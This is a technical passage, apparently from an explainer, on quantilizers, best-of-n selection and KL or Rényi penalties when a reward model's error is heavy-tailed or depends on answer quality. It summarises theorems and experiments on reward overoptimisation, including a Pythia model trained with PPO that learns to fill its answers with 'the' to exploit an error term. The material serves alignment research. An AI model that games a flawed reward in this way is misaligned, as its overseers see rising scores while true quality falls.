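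One limit of the theorems that matters in practice, as MIRI reports, is that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Suppose half of all answers have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden harm of 100. The base policy's benefits and harms cancel out on balance, but its average harm, ignoring the benefits, is 50. Selecting from the top tenth may keep the harms and lose the benefits.

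Repeated selection also weakens the limit. Choosing from the top eighth in each of two rounds gives some pairs of answers a density ratio of 64, whereas choosing from the top eighth of all pairs gives at most 8. If the total harm is the sum of a separate harm from each round, its expected value is still at most 8 times what it would be without selection. That bound fails if the harm comes from the combination, as it could for a trading system whose daily decisions are each unremarkable. A reply to Alex Altair's *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023) notes that a chain of a hundred 99th-percentile actions is very different from a 99th-percentile plan. With M = 100 at each step, the density ratio of the whole chain can reach 10²⁰⁰.

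### Choosing the fraction

The cost bound also indicates how large M should be. Write k for the average overestimate, E_p0[max(D, 0)]. Since true reward is score minus error, top-1/M selection guarantees

E_p[r] ≥ E_p[s] − M k.

The operator can estimate the expected score for each M and choose the M with the best guarantee. Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) similarly proposes setting the fraction to allow as much optimisation as knowledge of the true objective supports.

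In Wahi's five-answer example, the score overrates *d* by 0.52 and *e* by 0.90. These answers have base probabilities 0.035 and 0.005, so k = 0.035 × 0.52 + 0.005 × 0.90 = 0.0227.

| M | Expected score | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.278 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.555 | 0.617 |
| 5 | 0.826 | 0.713 | 0.793 |
| 10 | 0.852 | 0.625 | 0.685 |
| 25 | 0.930 | 0.363 | 0.363 |

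The guarantee and the true reward are both highest at M = 5, although the calculation used only the scores and the number k. One can find the best cut-off by lowering it as long as the next answer's score exceeds the current guarantee. Here that includes *c*, which scores 0.80, and excludes *b*, which scores 0.45.

If the operator knows only k, no policy has a better guarantee than the top-fraction rule. For any policy whose largest density ratio is M, the entire overestimate might fall on the answer with that ratio, which would make the selected error M k. The guarantee is therefore at most the expected score minus M k, and by the optimality theorem the top-fraction rule has the highest expected score for each M. This argument allows a single error to be arbitrarily large, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the guarantee is too pessimistic for large M. At M = 200 it is −3.54, although true reward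 cannot fall below zero.

### Is a quantilizer just a maximiser with fewer bits?

One objection is that top-fraction selection merely restricts a maximiser to log₂ M bits of choice. In a long list of independent draws from the base policy, the first 3M entries contain an answer from the top 1/M with probability 95%. A maximiser that can only choose an entry from this list can therefore match a quantilizer using about log₂ M + 1.6 bits, which is under 12 bits for M = 1,000.

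The converse holds if the base policy favours strategies with short descriptions, as a generator of random programs does. A strategy that takes m bits to describe then has a base probability of around 2⁻ᵐ, so a quantilizer with M somewhat above 2ᵐ does at least as well as the best such strategy. By this argument, doubts about whether restricting a powerful system's output makes it safe apply equally to quantilizers.

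The arithmetic is right, but the effect of selection also depends on the options. Ten bits of selection from a list of random programs can pick out any program short enough to appear there, whatever it does. If the list instead contains drafts by a careful writer, ten bits pick out one of about a thousand drafts that the writer might have produced anyway, and the average harm is at most about a thousand times what it would be without selection.

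The objection does matter for tasks that the base policy almost never completes. Suppose it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and causes serious harm once in a million. With M = 1,000 and a score that recognises solutions, selection solves the problem every time and causes harm at most once in 1,000 attempts. If the base policy solves the problem only once in a billion attempts, the same reliability requires M = 1 billion, and the bound on the probability of harm exceeds 1. One of the replies to Altair uses curing cancer as an example of why an operator who wants something very unlikely under the base distribution cannot also restrict the system to likely actions.

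### Should the very top go too?

Altair asks why a quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring answers, since those are most likely to have exploited a flaw in the score. The quantilizer could instead pick an answer between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or take the one at the 99th.

Under Taylor's assumptions, both changes make things worse. Removing the top 1% from the top 10% spreads the same probability over 9% of the base policy's answers, so the largest density ratio rises from 10 to 11.1 while the expected score falls. Always returning one particular answer is even worse, because its density ratio is one divided by its base probability. If the cost can fall anywhere, the operator has no reason to expect it among the top-scoring answers in particular. In the discussion of *Explained Simply*, someone proposed sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles and was similarly told that a lower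 band would usually contain bad actions too.

The best selection rule changes if the operator knows more about where the errors lie. In Wahi's example, discarding the top 4% and drawing from the next 16% always returns *c*, whose true reward is 0.9, compared with 0.793 for the best top fraction. But the guarantee based on k alone falls from 0.713 to 0.658. The better result depends on knowing that the overrated answers have the highest scores, which the operator cannot infer from k.

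One reply to Altair shows how the best limit depends on what is known about the error. A quantilizer maximises a lower bound on true value when the score is close to the true value on average over the base policy. If the score becomes inaccurate quickly enough towards the top, the best rule can exclude the highest-scoring answers. If the operator knows the distributions of the true reward and of a heavy-tailed error added to it, they can calculate the best percentile, and the system should always pick the answer at that percentile.

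Such an operator could also replace each score s with the expected true reward of answers with that score, then choose the answer with the highest value. Cutting off the top is a rough version of that correction. The *AISC team report*, from a 2023 project on this kind of limited optimisation, likewise holds that ordinary maximisation is always optimal for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true objective. The case for choosing at random from a top fraction depends on the agent lacking such beliefs. Both the report and the reply to Altair warn that small mistakes in the assumed distributions can greatly change the calculated optimum, and the reply adds that this is especially true of mistakes in the error distribution.

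## Light-tailed and heavy-tailed error under ever harder selection

The guarantee based only on average error gets worse without limit as selection gets harder, because it covers the worst possible placement of the errors. To work out what happens to true reward, we need to know the distribution of the error and how the error relates to true reward. The simplest assumption is that error and true reward are independent, so knowing how good an answer is doesn't help predict the error in its score.

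### Two errors of similar size

If true reward and error are independent Gaussians, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they contribute equally to the score, so an answer with score s has an expected true reward of s/2. On average, half of any gain in score is a gain in true reward, however hard the system selects. Best-of-16 reaches an average score of 2.5 and an average true reward of 1.25, and best-of-1,000 reaches 4.6 and 2.3. If the error had a larger variance, true reward would make up a smaller share of the score, but that expected share would still be the same at every score.

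Now replace the error with a power law, P(D > x) = x⁻³ for x of at least 1. Its average is 1.5, but a constant shift does not affect which answer wins. Its standard deviation is 0.87, so by the usual measures this score is slightly better than the first: its correlation with true reward is 0.76 rather than 0.71. Numerical integration gives these values for the expected true reward of the returned answer:

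| Samples n | Gaussian error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.04 |

With power-law error, true reward peaks at around 20 samples and then falls almost back to the base policy's average. The largest error among n answers grows like n^(1/3), so it is about 10 for a thousand samples and 100 for a million. Over the same range, the largest true reward in the pool grows only from 3.2 to 4.9. (The common approximation √(2 log n) overestimates these values as 3.7 and 5.3, and Yano and colleagues use a corrected formula that removes most of the excess.) In a large pool, selection therefore returns the answer with the largest error. Since the error is independent of true reward, that answer is no better on average than a random one.

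Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples. True reward had a standard deviation of 2, and most of the error distributions had a standard deviation of 1. With Gaussian error, true reward kept rising as the number of samples grew. With heavy-tailed error (log-normal or Student's t), it typically peaked between 100 and 1,000 samples. With Lévy error, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite average, selection never noticeably raised true reward.

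### Two theorems about a rising cut-off

Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both outcomes. Their Theorem 5 makes four assumptions:

- r and D are independent under the base policy.
- r has a finite average.
- D is subexponential, meaning that P(D₁ + D₂ > x)/P(D > x) → 2 as x → ∞ for two independent errors D₁ and D₂.
- For some p > 1, tᵖ · P(r > t)/P(D > t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Then, as the cut-off t rises,

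E[r | s ≥ t] → E_p0[r].

Subexponential is a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is very large on its own. Power laws, log-normal distributions and tails like exp(−√x) are all subexponential. The last assumption is that true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error.

Theorem 6 also assumes independence and a finite average for r. It further requires that r have no upper bound and that the error satisfy P(D > t + 1)/P(D > t) → 0, as Gaussian error does. Under these conditions, E[r | s > t] → ∞.

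Both proofs start from the fact that requiring a score of at least t multiplies the base probability of each true reward r by a factor proportional to P(D ≥ t − r), the chance that the error makes up the difference. With standard Gaussian error and a cut-off of 10, an answer with true reward 2 is about 80 million times as likely to reach the cut-off as one with true reward 0, because an error of at least 8 is that much more common than one of at least 10. With the power law, it is only (10/8)³ ≈ 2 times as likely. At a cut-off of 100, that factor falls to 1.06, so a high score gives almost no information about which answer is better.

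To prove Theorem 5, Kwa and colleagues divide the possible true rewards into four ranges, using a margin h that grows slowly with t:

- Below −h, true rewards are rare to begin with, and the cut-off makes them rarer still.
- Between −h and h, the error's tail is so flat that the cut-off barely changes their relative probabilities.
- Between h and t − h, a high score needs both an unusually high reward and an unusually large error, which is much less likely than one enormous error.
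- Above t − h, reward alone nearly explains the score, but the fourth assumption makes such rewards too rare to matter.

Only the second range contributes in the limit, and its average approaches that of the base policy. To prove Theorem 6, it is enough to compare answers whose true reward is below some level c with those whose true reward is above c + 1. The ratio of the first group's probability to the second's is at most a constant times P(D > t − c)/P(D > t − c − 1), so it goes to zero as t rises. Since this holds for every c, expected true reward grows without bound.

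Keeping only answers with s ≥ t and choosing among them at random is top-fraction selection with M = 1/P(s ≥ t), so Theorem 5 applies directly to a quantilizer with a tiny fraction. Choosing at random within the fraction doesn't help, since almost every answer in it reached the cut-off because of error. The result also extends to best-of-n. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random draw from the base policy's answers above that score, so best-of-n is top-fraction selection with a random cut-off that rises with n.

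### Errors that neither theorem covers

An exponential error is light-tailed by the usual definition, but Theorem 6 does not apply because P(D > t + 1)/P(D > t) stays constant as t grows. If the error is exponential with standard deviation 1 and the true reward is a standard Gaussian, the cut-off multiplies the probability of each true reward r by a factor proportional to eʳ. This shifts the average true reward to 1, and harder selection does not raise it further. Gaussian error of the same size allows unlimited gains, but light tails in the usual sense are not quite enough to guarantee them.

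The requirement that p exceed 1 also matters. Suppose that P(r > x) = x^(−3.5) and P(D > x) = x⁻³, so that the error's tail is only slightly heavier than the true reward's. Among answers scoring above 10,000, about 99% score that high because of error. The other 1% have true rewards averaging 14,000, which raises the overall average to about 140, a hundred times the base average. As the cut-off rises, answers with high true rewards become a smaller share, but their average reward grows faster than their share shrinks.

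Heavy tails also differ in how quickly they inflate the score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers rewards with tails no heavier than exp(−x^θ) for some θ > 0, up to scale. For these, the average score under best-of-n grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ), and the paper concludes that best-of-n avoids the severe failures possible under a KL penalty. However, this bound applies only to the score. If the error's tail is exp(−√x) and true reward is Gaussian, average true reward still returns to the base average as n grows, by Theorem 5.

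### Useless and harmful selection

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They define the law as weak if the correlation between score and true reward among the top-scoring answers approaches zero, and strong if that correlation is negative.

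Their first example has a true reward spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent exponential error. Once the cut-off exceeds 1, the correlation is exactly zero and expected true reward stays constant, at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1 and at 0.58 if it is 1. With power-law error, the correlation becomes negative and expected true reward falls sharply after its peak, eventually returning to the unselected average of 0.5.

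The correlation between score and true reward is an awkward way to define these cases. With Gaussian reward and error, it also approaches zero, although half of every gain in score is still a gain in true reward. It falls because scores within a very small top fraction differ little from one another, so most of the remaining variation in true reward is unrelated to them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang therefore call this a very weak Goodhart's law, but an operator looking only at the correlation might stop selecting while there was still much to gain.

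Their result for two power laws also needs a correction. When the error has a heavier tail than the true reward but the two exponents differ by less than 1, as in the example with 3.5 and 3, the correlation stays positive. They report a negative correlation whenever the error's tail is heavier, but the constant they describe as positive is negative in this case. With this correction, the boundary agrees with Kwa and colleagues' requirement that p exceed 1.

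El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the selected fraction should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between score and true reward. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest allowed fraction is about the top half, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule comes from the example with evenly spread rewards and does not hold generally. In the earlier power-law example, it would allow nothing stricter than the top 87%, although true reward is highest when about the top 8% is selected.

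For log-normal error, their numerical results suggest that true reward rises, falls and then rises again to a new high. They have not proved this and warn that the computation may be unreliable. Theorem 5 covers this case, so true reward must eventually return to the base average even if it does rise a second time.

The harm described so far is the loss of earlier gains, and selection can do no worse than that when error and true reward are independent. An answer with a higher true reward needs a smaller error to reach any given cut-off, so it is at least as likely to reach it as a worse answer. The average true reward above the cut-off is therefore at least the base average, whether the error is light-tailed or heavy-tailed, and the same holds for best-of-n. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that preceded Kwa and colleagues' paper, uses "catastrophic" in this limited sense,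 by analogy with a neural network that forgets a task completely but does not become worse than random at it. According to a reply there, the aim was to show that bad outcomes are possible even when error and reward are independent.

### When the error depends on quality

The independence assumption is much more fragile than the distinction between tails. Suppose half of the base policy's answers are right, with true reward 1, and half are wrong, with true reward 0. All errors are Gaussian with mean zero. In one case, the errors have standard deviation 1 for right answers and 0.5 for wrong answers. In the other case, the two standard deviations are swapped.

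| Samples n | Right, if error grows with quality | Right, if error falls with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 83% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 67% |
| 100 | 100% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 9% |

Across all answers, the error has the same distribution in both cases, so the mean squared error is the same and the tail is equally light. In both cases, a random right answer outscores a random wrong one 81% of the time. The only difference is which answers have the larger errors, and that determines whether selecting from a thousand samples almost certainly succeeds or almost certainly fails.

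Yano and colleagues show that if right and wrong answers each have Gaussian scores, the group with the larger variance eventually wins, even if its average score is lower. They estimate that wrong answers catch up when

n ≈ exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. In the second case this gives about 7, and the share of right answers actually peaks at 5 samples.

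Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, extend this result to a continuous range of true rewards. They assume that the error is Gaussian with mean zero and that its standard deviation, σ(r), depends on true reward r and has a single peak. Under ever harder selection, true reward then approaches the level where σ(r) peaks, whether that is the best level, the worst or one in between. The proof uses the log probability that an answer of true reward r scores s. The error's spread matters more than true reward at extreme scores because the spread appears in a term of order s², while r itself appears only in a term of order s.

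Kwa and colleagues warned that their second theorem fails without independence, even if the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. In their counterexample, true reward is a standard Gaussian, and the score is exact except for answers with true reward between −1 and 1, which have Gaussian errors with a variance of 4. Scores above 6 then come from these mediocre answers more than a million times as often as from answers whose true reward is above 6. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected true reward as 0, but it is 1, because Gaussian error still favours the best of the mediocre answers. The example still shows that true reward can stop rising even with light-tailed, unbiased error.

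El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which true reward is never positive and answers become exponentially rarer as they get worse. The error has the same average and variance at every level of true reward, but its power-law tail is slightly heavier for worse answers. As the cut-off rises, the heavier tail eventually outweighs the rarity of the worst answers, and expected true reward falls without limit. Measuring the error's average and variance separately for good and bad answers would not reveal the problem.

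Direct evidence shows that real errors can depend on quality. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with known correct answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the best-scoring eighth of the answers was less accurate than the whole pool. All six were on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems, where best-of-32 with one reward model solved 17 percentage points fewer problems than a single random answer. Errors independent of quality could not cause a real fall like this, because selection would then do at least as well as the base policy. Kwa and colleagues also suspect dependence, because the reward models they examined seemed to have light tails even though other researchers had observed overoptimization.

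Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, go further and argue that harmful overoptimization is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because the conditions for better outcomes are narrow and nobody can tell in advance how much optimization is too much. The theorems they cite only weakly support the claim that harm is plausibly the default, because they establish which kinds of error cause harm but not how common those kinds are. Gui and colleagues found harmful overoptimization in only a small minority of their cases, though with no more than 32 samples.

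Suppose an otherwise Gaussian error, independent of true reward, has one chance in a million of coming from a power law instead. Gui and colleagues prove that with such a mixture, if true reward is bounded, the selected answer's expected true reward eventually returns to the base average as the number of samples grows, however rare the power-law errors are. Yet if true reward is on a scale from 0 to 1, these rare errors change the expected true reward of best-of-1,000 by at most 0.001. So a rise in true reward up to a thousand samples doesn't show that it would keep rising, though an operator may only need to know what happens up to that point.

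### What bounded rewards and scores change

When true reward has an upper limit, Theorem 6 no longer applies, and no selection rule can raise reward indefinitely. Gui and colleagues work out the limits for bounded true reward and independent error:

| Error | Limit of true reward | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | The highest possible | Very slow, for example with a shortfall proportional to 1/√(log n) |
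| Exponential tail | A fixed level between the base average and the maximum | Fast |
| Power law x^(−ν) | The base average | Excess over the average shrinks like n^(−1/ν) |

The last row shows why some heavy tails seem harmless in practice. By 512 samples, the factor n^(−1/ν) falls to 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but only to 0.81 for ν = 30. In simulations with ν = 30, true reward was still rising at 512 samples.

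Squeezing every score into the range from 0 to 1 with an increasing function bounds the errors but keeps the answers in the same order. Best-of-n and top-fraction selection depend only on that order, so true reward falls just as far as it would with the original scores.

Clipping helps because it creates ties. In the power-law example, suppose the system lowers every score above 3.1 to 3.1 and breaks ties at random. As n grows, best-of-n then approaches a random pick from the top 8%, with an expected true reward of about 1.3, and extra samples do no harm. Choosing that cap requires knowing roughly where the score stops being informative. Kwa and colleagues also note that clipping can distort the goal if true reward has a heavy tail. For instance, a trading system rewarded with clipped profits would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

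If some answers reach a score's maximum, very hard selection eventually yields the average true reward of those answers, as with pass-or-fail unit tests. A heavy tail in the sense of Hsu and colleagues affects how soon this happens. A language model with a length limit can give only finitely many answers, so enough samples always lead to the top-scoring ones. The theorems about tails describe what happens to true reward before that point.

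## Why a small KL divergence does not contain heavy-tailed error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually penalises a policy's KL divergence from p0, in the hope that staying close to p0 limits how much of the score's error the policy picks up. For sub-Gaussian error it does, because the average selected error is at most μ + a√(2KL). Kwa and colleagues prove that for heavy-tailed error, the average selected error can be arbitrarily large under any KL limit above zero, however small.

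### A large gain for almost no divergence

Their Theorem 1 applies to any quantity that has a heavy-tailed distribution and a finite mean under the base policy. For every target M and every ε > 0, there is a policy under which the quantity's mean is above M and whose KL divergence from the base policy is below ε.

The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a constant c and a high threshold t, and let q be the base policy's chance of exceeding t. The new policy raises that chance to a = c/t by multiplying the probability of every answer above the threshold by the same factor, and it scales down all other answers equally. The answers above the threshold average more than t, so the change adds at least about c to the mean, whatever the threshold. Its cost is

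KL = a log(a/q) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − q)).

The second term is slightly negative, and the first is at most (c/t) log(1/q). If the quantity is heavy-tailed, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises. For a Gaussian, log(1/q) grows like t²/2, so the KL divergence increases with the threshold. An exponential distribution is the boundary case: with a mean of 1, the KL divergence approaches c nats.

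Take the power-law error from the previous section, with tail x⁻³, mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.87, again independent of true reward. Errors above t average 1.5t. With c = 10, reweighting answers by their error gives these results:

| Threshold | Base chance of exceeding it | New chance | Added to mean score | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
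| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 | 10⁷ |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻²¹ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.00003 | 10⁹ |

In the first row, the gain is roughly 0.01 × 1,500 = 15. The first term of the KL divergence is 0.01 × log(10⁷) = 0.161, and the second term subtracts 0.010, which leaves about 0.151 nats. If the error were Gaussian with the same standard deviation, a gain of 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 150 nats.

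Chi-squared divergence moves in the opposite direction from KL divergence because it has no logarithm to shrink the large density ratios. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean error can rise by at most the error's standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so a chi-squared limit of 1 would have kept the rise below 0.87.

A heavier KL penalty doesn't help. Even with a penalty weight of 1,000, the policy in the last row gains 15 and is penalised only 0.03. For this error, the average of exp(s/T) under the base policy is infinite at every T, so the KL-penalised objective has no maximum and the exponentially tilted policy does not exist.

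### True reward under light and heavy tails

Theorem 2 covers quantities that are light-tailed under the base policy. A limit on KL divergence bounds the mean of such a quantity, and the possible change in the mean shrinks to zero along with the divergence. If true reward is light-tailed, a policy with very little divergence therefore cannot be much better than the base policy. For example, if true reward is a standard Gaussian under the base policy, no policy within 0.0024 nats can raise its mean by more than 0.07. If such a policy raises the expected score by 15, nearly all of that gain must be error. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for the limiting case, in which the expected score goes to infinity while true reward ends up no higher than the base policy's.

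Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models, which choose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The proof relies on the facts that adding a particular token to a given text always produces the same longer text and that the score depends only on the finished answer. One can therefore reweight finished answers as in Theorem 1 and then work out the next-token probabilities that produce the new distribution. The KL divergences at each step add up to the divergence between the distributions of finished answers, so generating token by token does not increase the total divergence.

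Theorem 4 covers the favourable case, in which true reward and error are independent and light-tailed, true reward has no upper limit, and the score is continuous. The expected true reward of the optimal policy then goes to infinity as the weight T on the KL penalty goes to zero.

The published proof is circular because its last step assumes that true reward diverges. A direct argument works under a slightly stronger condition. The optimal policy weights each answer by exp(s/T), which is exp(r/T) · exp(D/T). Because r and D are independent under the base policy, the factor exp(D/T) has no effect on r, and true reward has the same distribution as if the system had optimised it without any error. Its mean therefore rises towards the highest possible value as T falls. If r and D are both standard Gaussians, each has a mean of 1/T under the optimal policy, and the KL divergence is 1/T² nats.

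The stronger condition is that exp(s/T) must have a finite average for every T. An exponential error with mean 1 is light-tailed but violates this condition. With a standard Gaussian true reward, the optimal policy exists only for T above 1. As T falls towards 1, the mean error goes to infinity while the mean true reward approaches 1, which is also its upper limit under top-fraction selection with this error.

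### Whether training would find such a policy

Theorem 1 proves that bad policies exist within any KL limit, but not that training reaches one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, and think it more likely that under a KL penalty the score and the divergence would both grow without limit, which leaves room for true reward to grow too. A bad policy would also be hard to find in practice, because a reinforcement learning algorithm learns from answers it has sampled. In the example, an error above 1,000 turns up once in a billion draws from the base policy, so a run that sampled ten million answers from that policy would have a 1% chance of seeing one.

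Training finds large errors more easily when smaller ones lead towards them. Kwa and colleagues demonstrated this by training Pythia 1B, a small language model, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They treated a reward model's output as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with slightly too many uses of "the". Later it filled its answers with the word, and the score passed one billion. The experiment shows that a KL target alone does not always prevent this failure, but it is weak evidence of how often the failure happens with ordinary reward models, because the researchers added the error deliberately and did not clip the rewards.

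Kwa and colleagues also expect a fixed KL limit to leave true reward near the base level. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it gives a hugely overrated answer, and how overrated that answer is. Making the overrated answers more extreme increases the divergence, which the system can offset by lowering ordinary quality or by giving overrated answers less often. Once most of the expected score comes from overrated answers, lowering ordinary quality reduces the score less than giving fewer of them. The argument is informal and assumes that the system can find ever more extreme errors.

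Best-of-n cannot produce these policies with such a small KL divergence. Its density ratio never exceeds n, while the largest ratio is ten million for the first policy in the table and 100 billion for the second. Even if best-of-n selected on the error alone, best-of-2 would raise the mean error by only 0.3, with a KL divergence of 0.19 nats. Raising the mean error by 15 would take about 1,800 samples and a KL divergence of 6.5 nats.

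This protection comes from the computation that sampling requires. A system could return the best of a billion draws for 1.1% of prompts and a single draw for the rest. It would gain 15 with a KL divergence of at most 0.22 nats, but it would need about 11 million draws per prompt on average. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* gives a similar example, in which a selector returns the best of n draws with probability c/log n and a random one otherwise. The selector's KL divergence from the base policy stays below c, but for error tails of the form exp(−x^θ) with θ below 1, its mean score grows without limit as n rises.

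### Clipping the score

A bounded score rules out infinite gains, and Kwa and colleagues name bounded or light-tailed rewards as a way to prevent the catastrophic case. Squeezing the scores into a fixed range does not change best-of-n, but it greatly changes a KL-penalised policy, because that policy's weights depend on the size of the scores.

Capping the score removes the infinite case, but a cap far above the range of ordinary scores still allows a lot of harm. If the system in the example lowers every score above 1,000 to 1,000, the policy in the first row still gains 10 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, while the second gains only 0.1. With a cap of 10, the first policy gains less than 0.1. These figures ignore the small contribution of true reward.

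Researchers who use reinforcement learning on Atari games commonly clip each change in the game's score to between −1 and 1. Clipping can distort the goal when extreme rewards are real, as in the earlier trading example.

### Limiting a stricter divergence

Another remedy leaves the score alone and changes the limit. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 is

D_α = log(E_p[w^(α−1)]) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals log C at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α goes to infinity. Higher orders give more weight to the answers whose probability has risen most.

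*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* derives the policy with the highest expected score under a Rényi limit. Its density ratio is proportional to

max(s − t, 0)^(1/(α−1)),

with the cut-off t chosen to meet the limit exactly. (If the limit is loose enough, all the probability goes to the top-scoring answers.) The weight grows as a power of the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. At α = 2 it grows linearly, the case behind the chi-squared algorithm discussed later.

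In the power-law example, suppose all answers are equally good, so that scores differ only through error, and limit the chi-squared divergence to 1, which is a Rényi limit of log 2 at order 2. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by 1 + (D − 1.5)/0.87. This raises the mean score by 0.87, the most the limit allows. The chance of an error above 1,000 rises from one in a billion to about 1.7 in a million, compared with one in a hundred under the first policy in the table. The slower growth of the weights limits the influence of extreme scores. The paper credits the truncation, but truncation only removes answers below t.

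The paper's guarantee makes the same tail assumption as its best-of-n bound, that the score's tails are no heavier than exp(−x^θ), up to scale. This includes many heavy-tailed distributions but no power law, so it excludes the x⁻³ example. Let X be the score minus its base-policy average, and let K be a scale for which E[exp((|X|/K)^θ)] ≤ 2 under the base policy. Then every policy satisfies

E_p[s] − E_p0[s] ≤ K · (2^(1/θ) · [D_α + c]^(1/θ) + 2),

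where c depends only on α and θ. A finite Rényi limit therefore prevents infinite gains in score. The bound is loose for small divergences, however. With θ = 1/2 and α = 2 it is at least 8.9K even when the policy is the base policy and the gain is zero. It also limits only the score, so true reward could still fall.

Applying Kwa and colleagues' construction to the x⁻³ error gives a Rényi divergence that still vanishes for any order below 1.5, so limiting a divergence of such an order fails just as limiting the KL divergence does. In general, containing a power-law error with tail x^(−ν), where ν > 1, requires an order above ν/(ν − 1). To choose the order, an operator therefore has to know something about the tail.

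The reward scores in the paper's experiments did not look heavy-tailed at first, so the researchers made them heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This stretches the extremes but preserves the ranking of the answers. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these scores, which came from a small reward model. They used a larger reward model, which played no part in training, as a stand-in for true reward. Under a KL penalty, the larger reward model's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off.

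In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model to find token sequences that a Skywork reward model overrates, including nonsensical ones. Under a KL penalty, the target score kept climbing while a second reward model's score rose and then fell. At orders 2 and 4, both scores tended to rise together and then flatten.

Both results agree with the theory, but all the penalties had a weight of 1. Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so for any given policy a higher-order penalty was at least as large. Stronger regularisation may therefore explain some of the stability in the higher-order runs. Both experiments also used a reward model with its own errors as the stand-in for true reward.

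### How heavy the tails of real scores are

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 answers sampled from Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random text looked roughly Gaussian, as did Starling's on the sampled answers. Starling's scores on random text were harder to classify because of one outlier that might indicate a heavier tail.

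Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama that a policy returning it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.35 nats, while its average score would rise by only about 0.02. With the same divergence, a system could return the best of 1.7 million ordinary answers. The search result fell far short of the gains at small divergence described in Theorem 1, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

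More recent measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores a newer Skywork model gave to a small Llama model's work on competition maths questions. The full distributions were skewed and often had several peaks, but a Gaussian fitted the top 20% well. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers per problem with six reward models and fitted standard distributions to the scores for one model's answers to maths problems. For wrong answers scored by an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, a skewed Gaussian passed a goodness-of-fit test on 67% of problems, an ordinary Gaussian on 45%, and a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, on 3%.

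Such estimates are easy to get wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) estimated the tail index of toxicity scores for text from four language models. The index is 1/ν for a power law x^(−ν) and zero for an exponential tail. Adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000. Two models also appeared to differ at one of five thresholds, but not at the other four.

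Zhou's scores were probabilities, and their tail index was 0.9 to 1.2, which would indicate a very heavy tail. After Zhou converted them to log-odds, the index fell to between −0.18 and 0. Zhou concludes that the true tails are light and that the upper limit on probabilities had distorted the first estimate. But the conversion itself probably explains much of the change. For small probabilities, the log-odds nearly equal the logarithm of the probability, and the logarithm of a variable with a power-law tail always has an exponential tail. An operator should therefore measure the tail on the scale that the KL penalty will use.

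All these studies measured the score s, which could have a light tail even if the error has a heavy one. Kwa and colleagues think this is unlikely, because true reward would have to cancel the largest errors. A more serious limitation is that a trained policy may favour answers too rare to have appeared in the samples used to measure the tail, because a KL limit allows far larger density ratios than best-of-n does.

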